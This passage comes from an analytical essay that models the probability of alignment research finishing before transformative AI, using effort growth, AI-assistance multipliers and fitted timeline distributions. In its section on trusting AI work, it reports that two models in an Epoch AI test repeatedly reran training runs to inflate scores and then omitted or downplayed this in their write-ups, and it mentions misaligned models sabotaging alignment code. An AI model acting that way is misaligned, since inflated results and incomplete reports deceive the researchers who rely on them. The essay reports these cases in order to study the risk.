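Constant weights don't affect how fast the total grows, but a change in the mix of researchers does. Suppose nobody leaves the field and each person counts as half a researcher for their first two years. If the field grows 20% a year, newcomers make up 31% of it and the effective headcount is 85% of the nominal one. At 50% growth, newcomers make up 56% and the effective headcount falls to 72% of the nominal one. Faster hiring therefore adds less effective work than the headcount suggests, at least until the newcomers gain experience.

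Researchers may also get in one another's way, or compete for the same computers. If doubling the headcount multiplies the yearly output by 2^β, with β below 1, the effective rate of work is

h₀ × (h(t) / h₀)^β

With β = 0.5, a headcount that grows by 20% a year produces output that grows by only 9.5% a year. The same rule should apply to the past, when the field was smaller and each person presumably contributed more. The total then grows from 10,000 to 15,800 in five years, which is 1.58-fold instead of 2.49-fold, and the log-uniform answer drops from 23% to 12%.

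That value of β is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so β is about 0.5 when labour grows but computing power doesn't. If developers gave alignment teams computing power in proportion to their size, β would rise towards 1. Theoretical work needs little computing power, but adding people to it creates other problems.

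Old work can also lose its relevance. If it does so at a constant rate δ, cumulative effort follows

dE/dt = h(t) − δE

Under steady growth the relevant total is h / (ln(1 + g) + δ). If effort grows by 20% a year and δ is 10% a year, 65% of all past work still counts, and the relevant total also grows by 20% a year. The decay therefore cancels out if the requirement was estimated from the share of the useful work already done, but it has to be included if the requirement was taken from steam engines or Apollo.

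Decay matters much more if hiring stops. If the field stays at 1,820 researchers and δ is 10%, the relevant total can never exceed 18,200 researcher-years, because at that point old work becomes obsolete as fast as researchers produce new work. The field would then never reach 70,000.

The loss could also happen all at once. If alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough, much of the past work might not help find it. If half of the 10,000 researcher-years turned out to be useless but all future work counted, the five-year total would be 19,900 researcher-years.

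### Work that cannot be done in parallel

Adding people does little to speed up some kinds of work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, a talented newcomer with the vision to lead research starts a new line of work and does little to speed up anyone else's. He says assistants and operational support might make one such person twice as fast. In what he calls a crappy toy model, every researcher's approach would work but takes 30 years, so hiring more researchers would not produce a solution any sooner.

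Soares concedes that real approaches differ in length, so more attempts help a little, though how much depends on how widely the lengths vary. Suppose each approach independently takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length in that range equally likely. With n approaches, the fastest takes 20 + 20/(n + 1) years on average, which is 30 years for one approach, 24 for four and 22 for nine. Adding more approaches never brings it below 20. If some approaches might take only three years, a large field would be much more valuable, because it would be more likely to include one of them.

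One commenter supported Soares with the history of other fields, estimating that a demanding new field takes 30 to 40 years to mature. This is partly because the founders' first students tend to add details to the founders' ideas, and serious criticism comes a generation later. The commenter judged alignment to be 10 to 15 years old and knew of no field that had shortened the process. Another reader asked whether anyone had estimated what fraction of the research has to happen in sequence, an input the model requires, and got no answer.

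Dearnaley's account of the field suggests that more of the work can be done in parallel. He thinks researchers used to pursue projects that their colleagues privately considered pointless, but now increasingly share theories, tools and standard experiments. He also expects the field to add layers of precautions, which many people can work on at the same time. Soares's argument is strongest for conceptual work and weak for that kind of engineering, so the amount of serial work left depends on which kind is still needed.

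To include it, let S be the minimum number of years the remaining work would take with unlimited staff. The completion probability becomes

P(R ≤ E(T) and S ≤ T)

If there is a 40% chance that S exceeds five years, and S is independent of R, the log-uniform answer falls from 23% to 14%. But S and R are probably related. If alignment needs under 24,900 researcher-years, it probably doesn't need decades of thought either, so the answer would stay closer to 23%.

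### AI labour as a multiplier

AI systems already do part of the research. If they make each researcher m times as productive, cumulative effort is

E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ m(s) h(s) ds

and the difficulty is to estimate m. The best evidence concerns research on making AI more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from the company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result: Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

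When progress doubles, m can be well above 2. Cotra points out that capabilities depend on computing power for training as well as on better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that today's multiplier is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

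Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers have become faster has strong reason to give them more computing power. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Under this formula, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if computing power for experiments stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times the labour if computing power rises in proportion to labour. An estimate of m based on the same speed-up could therefore be 2.5, 5 or 10.

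It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to alignment. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that AI agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but argues that in much real research it is not. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, two models had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for training time. Newer models that already knew the method came closer but still fell short. This result doesn't contradict METR's, because a model can greatly speed up a human researcher without being able to replace one.

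What limits the speed-up is the work that AI doesn't accelerate. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter observed that if half of a job is something other than coding, faster coding can at most double the output. More generally, if a share v of the work must proceed at human speed and AI makes the rest m times as fast, the overall multiplier is

1 / (v + (1 − v)/m)

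With m = 10, the overall multiplier is 2.7 if people have to do 30% of the work at their own pace, and 1.8 if they have to do half. Even infinitely fast AI would raise these multipliers only to 3.3 and 2.

The table applies these multipliers to the base case. In most rows the help arrives only in the final year, on the assumption that AI good enough to transform alignment research will not exist long before transformative AI does. The last two columns use log-uniform distributions that start at 10,000 researcher-years.

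| AI help | Total after 5 years | Chance of finishing, median 70,000 | Chance of finishing, median 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,900 | 23% | 20% |
| 1.8 times in the final year | 28,300 | 27% | 23% |
| 2.7 times in the final year | 31,900 | 30% | 25% |
| 10 times in the final year | 62,200 | 47% | 40% |
| 2.7 times in all five years | 50,200 | 41% | 35% |

The last column is safer to use once the effort includes AI labour. The median of 70,000 already leaves out some of the laborious work that AI might do, so adding AI labour to the effort would count that help twice.

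With a tenfold multiplier from AI, cumulative effort rises sharply just before the deadline. The field does 41,500 researcher-years of work in the final year, twice as much as in its entire history up to then. Even three months of this would add about 10,000 researcher-years beyond what people would have done unaided, as much as the field has done since 2001. The length of the period of fast research before transformative AI arrives matters most, and it can't be worked out from a forecast of the arrival date alone. The AI that speeds up this research may also make transformative AI arrive sooner.

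AI labour might help with serial work too. Cotra says that a tenfold uplift is more like letting each researcher live through ten days for every calendar day than like giving them nine colleagues. If so, four ordinary years and one year at tenfold speed would contain 14 years of thinking time, which would greatly weaken Soares's objection. But this requires AI to speed up thinking as well as coding, and long experiments would still take just as long.

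### How far people can trust the work

The disagreement about AI labour is largely about v, the share of the work that people must still do themselves. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that v can become small. He argues that an AI able to do alignment research safely at the level of top experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. People who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could therefore build the research AI first and use it to go faster. He expects AI to do best at research that experiments or formal proofs can check. A large amount of that research could then improve the methods for checking conceptual work, which people now judge mostly by thinking about it and often disagree about.

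He sees many ways for this to fail, including sabotage by the AI and running out of time. Even an AI with no hostile aims is harder to check than a human colleague. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research and not just to please whoever evaluates it, but they may lack that evidence for an AI.

Dearnaley agrees that AI could contribute millions of person-years within a few years, leaving people to plan, supervise, check and replicate. But he thinks much of the research on existential risks consists of those tasks, so v would stay large. He compares letting an imperfectly aligned AI solve alignment to asking what may be a fox to build a hen-house, and notes that researchers have already seen misaligned models sabotage code meant for alignment research.

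The Epoch AI test gives some support to his caution. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though it was clear in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. One write-up barely mentioned the reruns and the other left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully. Much alignment research lacks even the numerical score that this task provided for checking. Carlsmith may be right about what better checking could eventually achieve, but for the next few years an overall multiplier of 2 or 3 seems easier to defend than 10.

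Developers in a hurry might skip the checks on AI work because doing so raises the chance of finishing. In the table, with a median of 70,000, a tenfold multiplier in the final year gives a 47% chance of finishing, compared with 30% when people do 30% of the work at their own pace. About 19 percentage points of either figure come from the first four years, before AI helps. If unchecked AI work has a chance c of containing a fatal flaw that nobody notices, the 47% becomes 19% + 28% × (1 − c), which is still higher than 30% unless c is above about 60%. This comparison understates the risk of skipping the checks because it treats a false solution as no worse than an unfinished one. A false solution is worse because developers who wrongly believe alignment is solved no longer have that reason to wait.

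## The distribution of arrival dates

The base case assumes that transformative AI arrives in exactly five years, but no forecaster claims to know the date that precisely. The model needs the whole timeline distribution F(t), the chance that transformative AI arrives within t years. Most forecasters publish a median, sometimes with one or two other percentiles, and often for a different event from the one that ends the time for alignment research. To get F(t) from a published forecast, one has to match the forecast event to the deadline, fit a curve to the percentiles, and remove the dates that have already passed.

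### Matching the forecast to the deadline

A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year by which that chance would reach a given level.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several events that people mean by "timelines", including the development of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the point at which AI takes over AI research, and a visible takeover by AI. It also lists a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This point best matches the model's deadline, because alignment research finished after it comes too late to use.

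Most forecasts date an ability instead, so the forecaster has to add a gap:

T = forecast date + G

G is positive if the ability comes before the deadline and negative if it comes after. Suppose a forecast predicts when AI will be able to do AI research without people, and a forecaster expects the point of no return six months to two years after that. The forecaster should then add a gap drawn from that range to the predicted date, which makes the distribution later and slightly wider. Leaving G out sets it to zero, which may be right, but the forecaster should choose that value deliberately.

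### Fitting a curve to percentiles

A common choice of curve is the log-normal, because an arrival time can't be negative and could be very long. Two percentiles are enough to determine it. If a forecaster gives probability p₁ to arrival within t₁ years and p₂ to arrival within t₂ years, then

σ = (ln t₂ − ln t₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

ln(median) = ln t₁ − σz₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve with probabilities p₁ and p₂ below them. For the lower quartile z is −0.674, for the median 0, and for the upper quartile 0.674.

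Much can depend on which two percentiles one picks, as a forecast from 2022 shows. Cook and Corlouer fitted log-normals to pairs of points, and for guidance they quoted the forecast for AGI on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. On 6 October 2022, its users put the lower quartile at 2030, the median at 2040 and the upper quartile at 2072, which are 8, 18 and 50 years from 2022. A log-normal can fit any two of these points but not all three.

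| Quartiles used | σ | What the curve implies for the third | Chance by 2023 | Chance by 2025 | Chance by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and median | 1.20 | Upper quartile in 2062, not 2072 | 0.8% | 7% | 14% |
| Lower and upper | 1.36 | Median in 2042, not 2040 | 1.4% | 8% | 15% |
| Median and upper | 1.51 | Lower quartile in 2028, not 2030 | 2.8% | 12% | 20% |

The third curve gives more than three times the first curve's chance of AGI within a year. A log-normal has only one spread parameter, so stretching its late end to reflect users' view that AGI might take until 2072 also stretches its early end, even though that view implies nothing about 2023. When the deadline is close, it is better to fit the lower quartile and the median, because they describe the years that matter. Fitting all three points by least squares gives a median of 2041 and a 16% chance of AGI by 2027, but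 the curve misses every quartile slightly.

The result also depends on whether a published year is a median or a mode (the single most likely year). The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects newspapers that had confused the two. The mode of a log-normal is its median multiplied by e^(−σ²), so the first curve in the table has its mode in 2026, fourteen years before its median. Entering a mode as a median would make the timeline far too short.

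### Removing the years that have passed

An old forecast needs the same conditioning as the required effort. If c years have passed since the forecast without an arrival, the chance of arrival within t years of the original date becomes

P(T ≤ t, given T > c) = (F(t) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

The three 2022 curves placed between 11% and 16% of their probability on the four years that have since passed without AGI. Removing that share and rescaling the rest gives chances of 20%, 18% and 19% that AGI arrives in the five years to 2031. The curves now nearly match because the years on which they differed have passed.

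When a forecast has a percentile close to the present, we can condition on the system not having arrived yet without using a curve. An earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had quartiles of October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038. If nobody had announced such a system by October 2026, we would remove the first 25% of the probability and divide what is left by 75%. The chance of one by April 2030 then falls from 50% to 25/75, or 33%, and the chance by April 2038 falls from 75% to 50/75, or 67%.

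The fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived is usually a small part of the evidence. Conditioning the 2022 curves on this fact alone moves their medians later, to between 2043 and 2046. Metaculus users instead moved their median about ten years earlier, because they had also seen what AI systems learned to do in the meantime. Starting from a current forecast is therefore much better than conditioning an old one.

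### Forecasts from late 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when two milestones will arrive. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel similarly shortened its timelines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

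| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Public announcement of the first general AI system | Median of November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |

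Two of these forecasts are conditional, so their numbers need adjusting before they go into the model. In the first, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, should enter 40%.

The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057. A log-normal fitted to the first two points (σ = 1.04, median 31 years from 2026) gives 58% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, so one curve describes this whole forecast.

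The panel also forecast a demanding event. Under its definition, AGI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panellists must then agree that it exists. AI could pass the point of no return well before then, so G is probably negative for this forecast, perhaps by years.

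There is some evidence that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. METR's measurements reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The short forecasts have problems too. They are not independent, since METR's report was the largest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Mowshowitz describes many other people revising their timelines in response to it. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a probability of under 4% to the acceleration they now infer from METR's findings. This is a good reason to shorten the timeline, but also to widen its range of dates, because a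 model that so recently gave the acceleration such a low probability was probably too confident.

Their own methods give dates more than a year apart. The main model has a median of February 2027 for SAR when restricted to runs that match METR's current estimate. A simple extrapolation of the staff-reported speedup from AI reaches SAR in mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. Sentinel's forecasters already differed widely before the revision, with individual medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

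Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more important objection, which is about which event the evidence covers. METR measured AI's effect on AI research, so its report is evidence about SAR. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because it may need data from fields outside AI, which would be slow to collect. METR's report is not evidence for or against that doubt.

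This objection matters less for the alignment deadline than for forecasts of superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the deadline is close to the arrival of SAR, however long TED-AI takes. If people could still correct a misaligned SAR, the deadline is closer to the arrival of TED-AI, and Tadepalli's doubts are a reason to place it later.

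### Timelines built from a hazard rate

A forecaster can also build the distribution from the chance of arrival in each year, without starting from anyone's percentiles. If h(s) is the hazard rate s years from now, then

F(t) = 1 − exp( −∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds )

A constant hazard rate gives an exponential distribution. If the median is five years, the rate is ln 2 / 5 per year, which means transformative AI has about a 13% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already.

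The rate need not be constant, and Davidson's semi-informative priors are a way of estimating it from very little information. He treats each year since the field of AI began in 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Each failed trial is evidence that the chance is low. After n failures, the estimated chance for the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

Here f is the first-trial probability, the chance one would have given to success in the first year, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly one holds that initial estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), f is 1/100, and a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 when v is 1 but only to 1/110 when v is 10.

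Davidson uses v = 1 and a central first-trial probability of 1/300. Seventy years of failure then lower the annual chance of AGI from 1/300 to only 1/370, and the chance of AGI in the next five years is 1.3%. With first-trial probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/100, the ends of his favoured range, the five-year chance is 0.5% and 2.9% respectively. The choice of first-trial probability affects the result much more than the record of failure does, which is why he says that past failure is not strong evidence against AGI soon.

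He gets higher figures when he counts each 1% increase in a research input as a trial. An input that grows by 20% a year gives about 18 trials a year, and one that triples each year gives about 110. In 2021 his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years as trials, 8% when he counted 1% increases in researcher-years, and 15% when he counted 1% increases in computing power. When he averaged the methods and assigned a 10% initial probability to AGI being impossible, he got 8%. Other assumptions that he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

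These numbers are now much too low to use as a timeline, and Davidson meant them as a starting point to update with further evidence. The method doesn't account for how capable current systems are. In 2022 Epoch AI thought this made the method's near-term forecasts too high, because AI was still far from AGI. By late 2026 the same omission makes them too low.

The shape is still useful. With v = 1, the distribution is almost exactly

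F(t) = t / (m + t)

where m is the median. Its hazard rate, 1/(m + t), falls as time passes, because every further year without AGI suggests that AGI is harder than it seemed. The current evidence suggests that the rate will instead rise for a few years, as AI speeds up the research that produces it. But if 2032 came without transformative AI, that would suggest some obstacle that faster research had not removed, and the rate should then fall. A log-normal has a hazard rate that rises and later falls, which makes it a reasonable default.

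### How the shape of the timeline changes the answer

With the log-uniform requirement from 10,000 to 490,000 researcher-years, and total effort growing by 20% a year, the chance that the work is finished within t years is

t × ln 1.2 / ln 49

The probability that the research is done rises by 4.7 percentage points a year, reaching 100% after 21.3 years. The probability that it is done before transformative AI arrives is therefore 4.7 points times the average arrival time in years, counting any arrival after 21.3 years as 21.3. The table compares timelines with the same median. The rising hazard rate is proportional to time, and the log-normal has σ = 1.2, as in the first 2022 fit.

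| Shape of timeline | Within 2 years (median 5) | Over 15 years (median 5) | Completion probability, median 5 years | Completion probability, median 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 0% | 0% | 23% | 7% |
| Rising hazard rate | 10% | 0.2% | 25% | 7% |
| Exponential | 24% | 13% | 32% | 10% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.2 | 22% | 18% | 36% | 14% |
| Falling hazard rate | 29% | 25% | 39% | 19% |

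Replacing the fixed five-year date with an exponential distribution that has the same median raises the probability of finishing the research in time from 23% to 32%. In the early half of cases, transformative AI arrives after 2.2 years on average, and the chance of finishing is 10%. In the late half, the average is 11.5 years after applying the cap, and the chance is 54%. An early arrival can lower the chance by at most 23 points from the five-year figure, while a late one can raise it by up to 77. The overall increase comes from the longer average wait, so most of it would disappear if the comparison held the mean fixed instead of the median.

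The last column uses a median of 1.5 years, or mid-2028, which is close to Sentinel's new date and a little later than most of the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. By then the field will have done about 13,100 researcher-years in total. If the arrival date is fixed at the median, the probability is 7% with the log-uniform requirement, 5% with the log-normal over remaining work and a σ of 1.8, and practically zero with a σ of 0.7. But timelines this short assume that AI is already speeding up research. If it multiplies alignment work by 2.7 in the final year, the 7% rises to 13%.

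At the other extreme, the expert panel's curve gives a probability of 84%. That figure depends on the field continuing to grow by 20% a year for two decades, to about 89,000 researchers, and it does not correct for the lateness of the event the panel forecast.

Someone who can't decide between these views should average the probabilities, not the dates. Giving equal weight to the panel's curve and an exponential with a median of 1.5 years produces a timeline with a median of 6.1 years, near the base case. A fixed date at 6.1 years would give a 29% chance of finishing the research in time, but the mixture gives 47%, and 42 of those percentage points come from the panel's curve. Half the weight seems too much for the panel, given how quickly AI reached its forecast for the end of 2026. If the panel's curve gets one fifth of the weight instead, the chance falls to 25%, with 17 points still coming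 from that curve.

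## Combining the inputs into one probability

If the arrival date is fixed or the research requirement is log-uniform, the completion probability takes one line of arithmetic. Otherwise, the chance of having finished doesn't rise in a straight line and we have to average it over many possible arrival dates, using an integral that also covers the simpler cases.

### The integral

If transformative AI arrives in exactly t years, the chance that researchers have finished is F_R(E(t)), where F_R is the cumulative distribution function of the required effort. In the base case with the log-uniform requirement, E(5) is 24,900, so the chance that they have finished if it arrives in five years is F_R(24,900), or 23%.

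Since we don't know the date, we weight each possible date by its probability. Let f_T(t) be the probability density of the arrival date, which is the slope of the timeline distribution. The chance that arrival falls in a short interval of length dt around t is then f_T(t) dt. Multiplying this by the chance of having finished, and adding up over all dates, gives

P = ∫₀^∞ f_T(t) F_R(E(t)) dt

This step assumes that learning the date would not change the distribution of R. *Exponential Distributions*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, teaches the same method using two people who arrive at random times. It calculates the chance that one arrives first if the other arrives at a known time x, then averages over x.

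Engineers use this integral to find the probability that a part is stronger than the load on it, which they call stress–strength reliability. *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026) derives it for one family of curves, where it is exactly one half when strength and load have the same distribution. The same is true of any two independent, continuous quantities with the same distribution, so this can be used to check a spreadsheet. If the date on which researchers finish has the same distribution as the arrival date, the completion probability should be 50%.

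We can also start from the requirement. Suppose that R is exactly r, and let τ(r) be the number of years until total effort reaches r. Researchers finish in time if transformative AI takes at least that long, so

P = ∫ f_R(r) [1 − F_T(τ(r))] dr

where f_R is the density of the required effort and F_T is the cumulative distribution function of the arrival date. If total effort grows at a continuous rate g, then E(t) = E(0)e^(gt) and τ(r) = ln(r / E(0)) / g. For growth of 20% a year, g is ln 1.2, or 0.182. Entering 0.20 instead would raise the five-year total from 24,900 to 27,200.

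The two forms differ when there is some chance that transformative AI never arrives. In that case the density f_T integrates to less than one, and the first form counts the missing probability as failure. The forecaster has to multiply the chance that AI never arrives by the probability that researchers would eventually finish, and add the result to the first form's total. The second form already includes this term, because 1 − F_T covers every case in which AI arrives later than τ(r) or not at all.

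### The calculation by hand

If transformative AI can arrive on only a few possible dates, the integral becomes a sum that fits in a small table. Suppose it arrives after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, with the probabilities below. The median is five years, as in the base case, and the amount of research required is log-uniform between 10,000 and 490,000 researcher-years.

| Arrival | Chance of this date | Total effort by then | Chance that this is enough | Contribution (points) |
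|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 12,000 | 4.7% | 0.9 |
| 2 years | 25% | 14,400 | 9.4% | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 25% | 24,900 | 23.4% | 5.9 |
| 10 years | 20% | 61,900 | 46.8% | 9.4 |
| 20 years | 10% | 383,400 | 93.7% | 9.4 |

The contributions add up to 28%. The two latest dates account for two thirds of that, although their combined probability is only 30%. Someone who thinks a 20-year wait is impossible, and moves its 10% probability to the five-year row, would get 21% instead.

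The second form of the integral gives the same total from a different table. Each row now covers a range of requirements, and the third column gives the earliest of the five dates that leaves enough time.

| Required effort | Chance of this range | Arrival must take at least | Chance of that | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 12,000 | 4.7% | 1 year | 100% | 4.7 |
| 12,000 to 14,400 | 4.7% | 2 years | 80% | 3.7 |
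| 14,400 to 24,900 | 14.1% | 5 years | 55% | 7.7 |
| 24,900 to 61,900 | 23.4% | 10 years | 30% | 7.0 |
| 61,900 to 383,400 | 46.8% | 20 years | 10% | 4.7 |
| Over 383,400 | 6.3% | More than 20 years | 0% | 0 |

Cases where alignment requires fewer than 24,900 researcher-years contribute 16 of the 28 percentage points. Most successes therefore involve a problem much easier than the median, and most also involve a late arrival of transformative AI. The two groups overlap less than one might expect, because a problem that needs 13,000 researcher-years will almost certainly be solved in time whatever the arrival date, and a ten-year wait allows enough research for many problems of medium difficulty.

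Using a spread of arrival dates also brings the estimates from different distributions for the research required closer together. With arrival in exactly five years, the narrow log-normal (σ = 0.7 over the remaining work) gives 2%, the wide one (σ = 1.8) gives 22%, and the Pareto gives 28%. With the five dates in the table, they give 19%, 26% and 28%. The narrow log-normal rises so much because it gives a 42% chance of finishing within ten years and over 99% within 20, and those two rows contribute nearly all of its 19%.

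A five-row table is accurate enough for the log-uniform requirement, whose chance of completion rises in a straight line over this period. It is too coarse for the narrow log-normal, whose chance rises from 2% to 42% between the fifth and tenth years. A forecaster using that distribution should divide a smooth timeline into steps of a year or less.

In their version of the integral, Cook and Corlouer also multiply each date's contribution by e^(−dt), where d is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe, or anything else unforeseen, makes the work useless before transformative AI arrives. They estimate d at 2%, with a 90% range from 0.5% to 5%. At 2%, the total in the table falls from 28% to 22%. The discount is small for near dates but removes a third of the 20-year row's contribution.

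### A log-uniform requirement

For some pairs of distributions we can solve the integral and skip the table. The log-uniform rule from the previous section, 4.7 percentage points for each year of the average wait, is one case of a general formula. Let H be the highest plausible requirement, and let the lowest be the effort already done, E(0). If effort grows at rate g, the chance that researchers have finished after t years is

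F_R(E(t)) = ln(E(0)e^(gt) / E(0)) / ln(H / E(0)) = gt / ln(H / E(0))

Averaging over arrival dates replaces t with the mean arrival time:

P = g × (mean arrival time) / ln(H / E(0))

The five dates in the table have a mean of 5.95 years. The formula gives 0.182 × 5.95 / ln 49, or 28%, which matches the table.

The width of the requirement's range affects the probability only through its logarithm. Raising the upper limit from 490,000 to 21.5 million researcher-years makes the range 44 times as wide but only doubles the logarithm, so the probability halves from 28% to 14%. The wider range is the one that just passed Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance.

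The cap on late arrivals still applies, so any arrival after effort reaches H counts as if it came at that point. The cap is 21.3 years if total effort grows by 20% a year, but only 9.6 years if it grows by 50%. At 50% growth, using the plain mean of 5.95 years would give a probability of 62%, but the correct answer is 50%, because effort would reach H before either of the two latest arrival dates.

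### A race between two hazards

The calculation is simple when the research requirement follows a Pareto distribution and the arrival date follows an exponential one. The Global Priorities Project post shows that if researchers have done z researcher-years without finishing, the next researcher-year has a chance of α/z of completing the work. When the total grows at rate g, researchers add gz researcher-years per year. Multiplying the two cancels z and gives a constant hazard rate of αg. With α = 0.36 and 20% growth, the field has about a 6.5% chance per year of finishing, however long it has been working.

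An exponential arrival date also has a constant hazard rate, λ. The question is then which of two random events with constant rates happens first. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* pictures this as a race between independent streams of random arrivals, where the winner is the stream that produces the first one. The chance that research wins is its share of the combined rate:

P = αg / (αg + λ)

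The integral confirms this. The chance of having finished by time t is 1 − e^(−αgt), and the density of arrival is λe^(−λt), so

P = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) (1 − e^(−αgt)) dt = 1 − λ / (λ + αg)

If transformative AI takes five years on average, λ is 20% a year and P is 6.5 / 26.5, or about 25%. P would be 50% if the average wait were about 15 years. If α were 1, as it is under the analogue of Laplace's rule, P would be 48%.

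The result depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If AI assistance doubled the growth rate of alignment effort and also halved the expected wait for transformative AI, the completion probability would stay at 25%. The log-uniform result would also stay the same within the formula's range, because it depends on g times the mean wait. AI assistance therefore raises the completion probability only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the arrival of transformative AI.

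The race also gives an easy way to include the lead time that developers need to put a finished method into use. Suppose that lead time is exponential as well, with rate μ. Because a constant hazard has no memory, the wait for transformative AI effectively starts afresh on the day the research finishes. The chance that developers then win the second race is μ / (μ + λ), and

P = αg / (αg + λ) × μ / (μ + λ)

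With a mean lead time of two years, μ is 50% a year and the second factor is 71%, so the probability falls from 25% to about 18%.

### A log-normal requirement and a normal arrival date

Suppose that the total requirement is log-normal with median M and log standard deviation σ, and that the arrival date is normal with mean m and standard deviation s years. Research finishes in time if R ≤ E(0)e^(gT). Taking logarithms gives

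ln R − gT ≤ ln E(0)

The left side is the difference between two independent normal quantities, so it is normal too. Its mean is ln M − gm and its variance is σ² + g²s². The completion probability is therefore

P = Φ( (gm − ln(M / E(0))) / √(σ² + g²s²) )

In the base case, M / E(0) is 7, g is 0.182 and m is 5. With σ = 1.8 and s = 2, the fraction is −1.034 / 1.837, or −0.56, and P is 29%. This log-normal includes requirements smaller than the work already done, so P has to be conditioned on the research not being finished yet. That lowers it to 17%, or to 22% with the adjusted starting median of 44,000.

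The normal curve for the arrival date has a similar defect, since it allows dates in the past. With a mean of five years, the probability of a past date is only 0.6% if the standard deviation is two years, but 16% if it is five, which would make the formula unreliable.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by g turns everything into years:

P = Φ( (m − ln(M / E(0)) / g) / √((σ/g)² + s²) )

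The completion date of the research is then normally distributed. In the base case, its median is 10.7 years from now and its standard deviation is 1.8 / 0.182, or 9.9 years.

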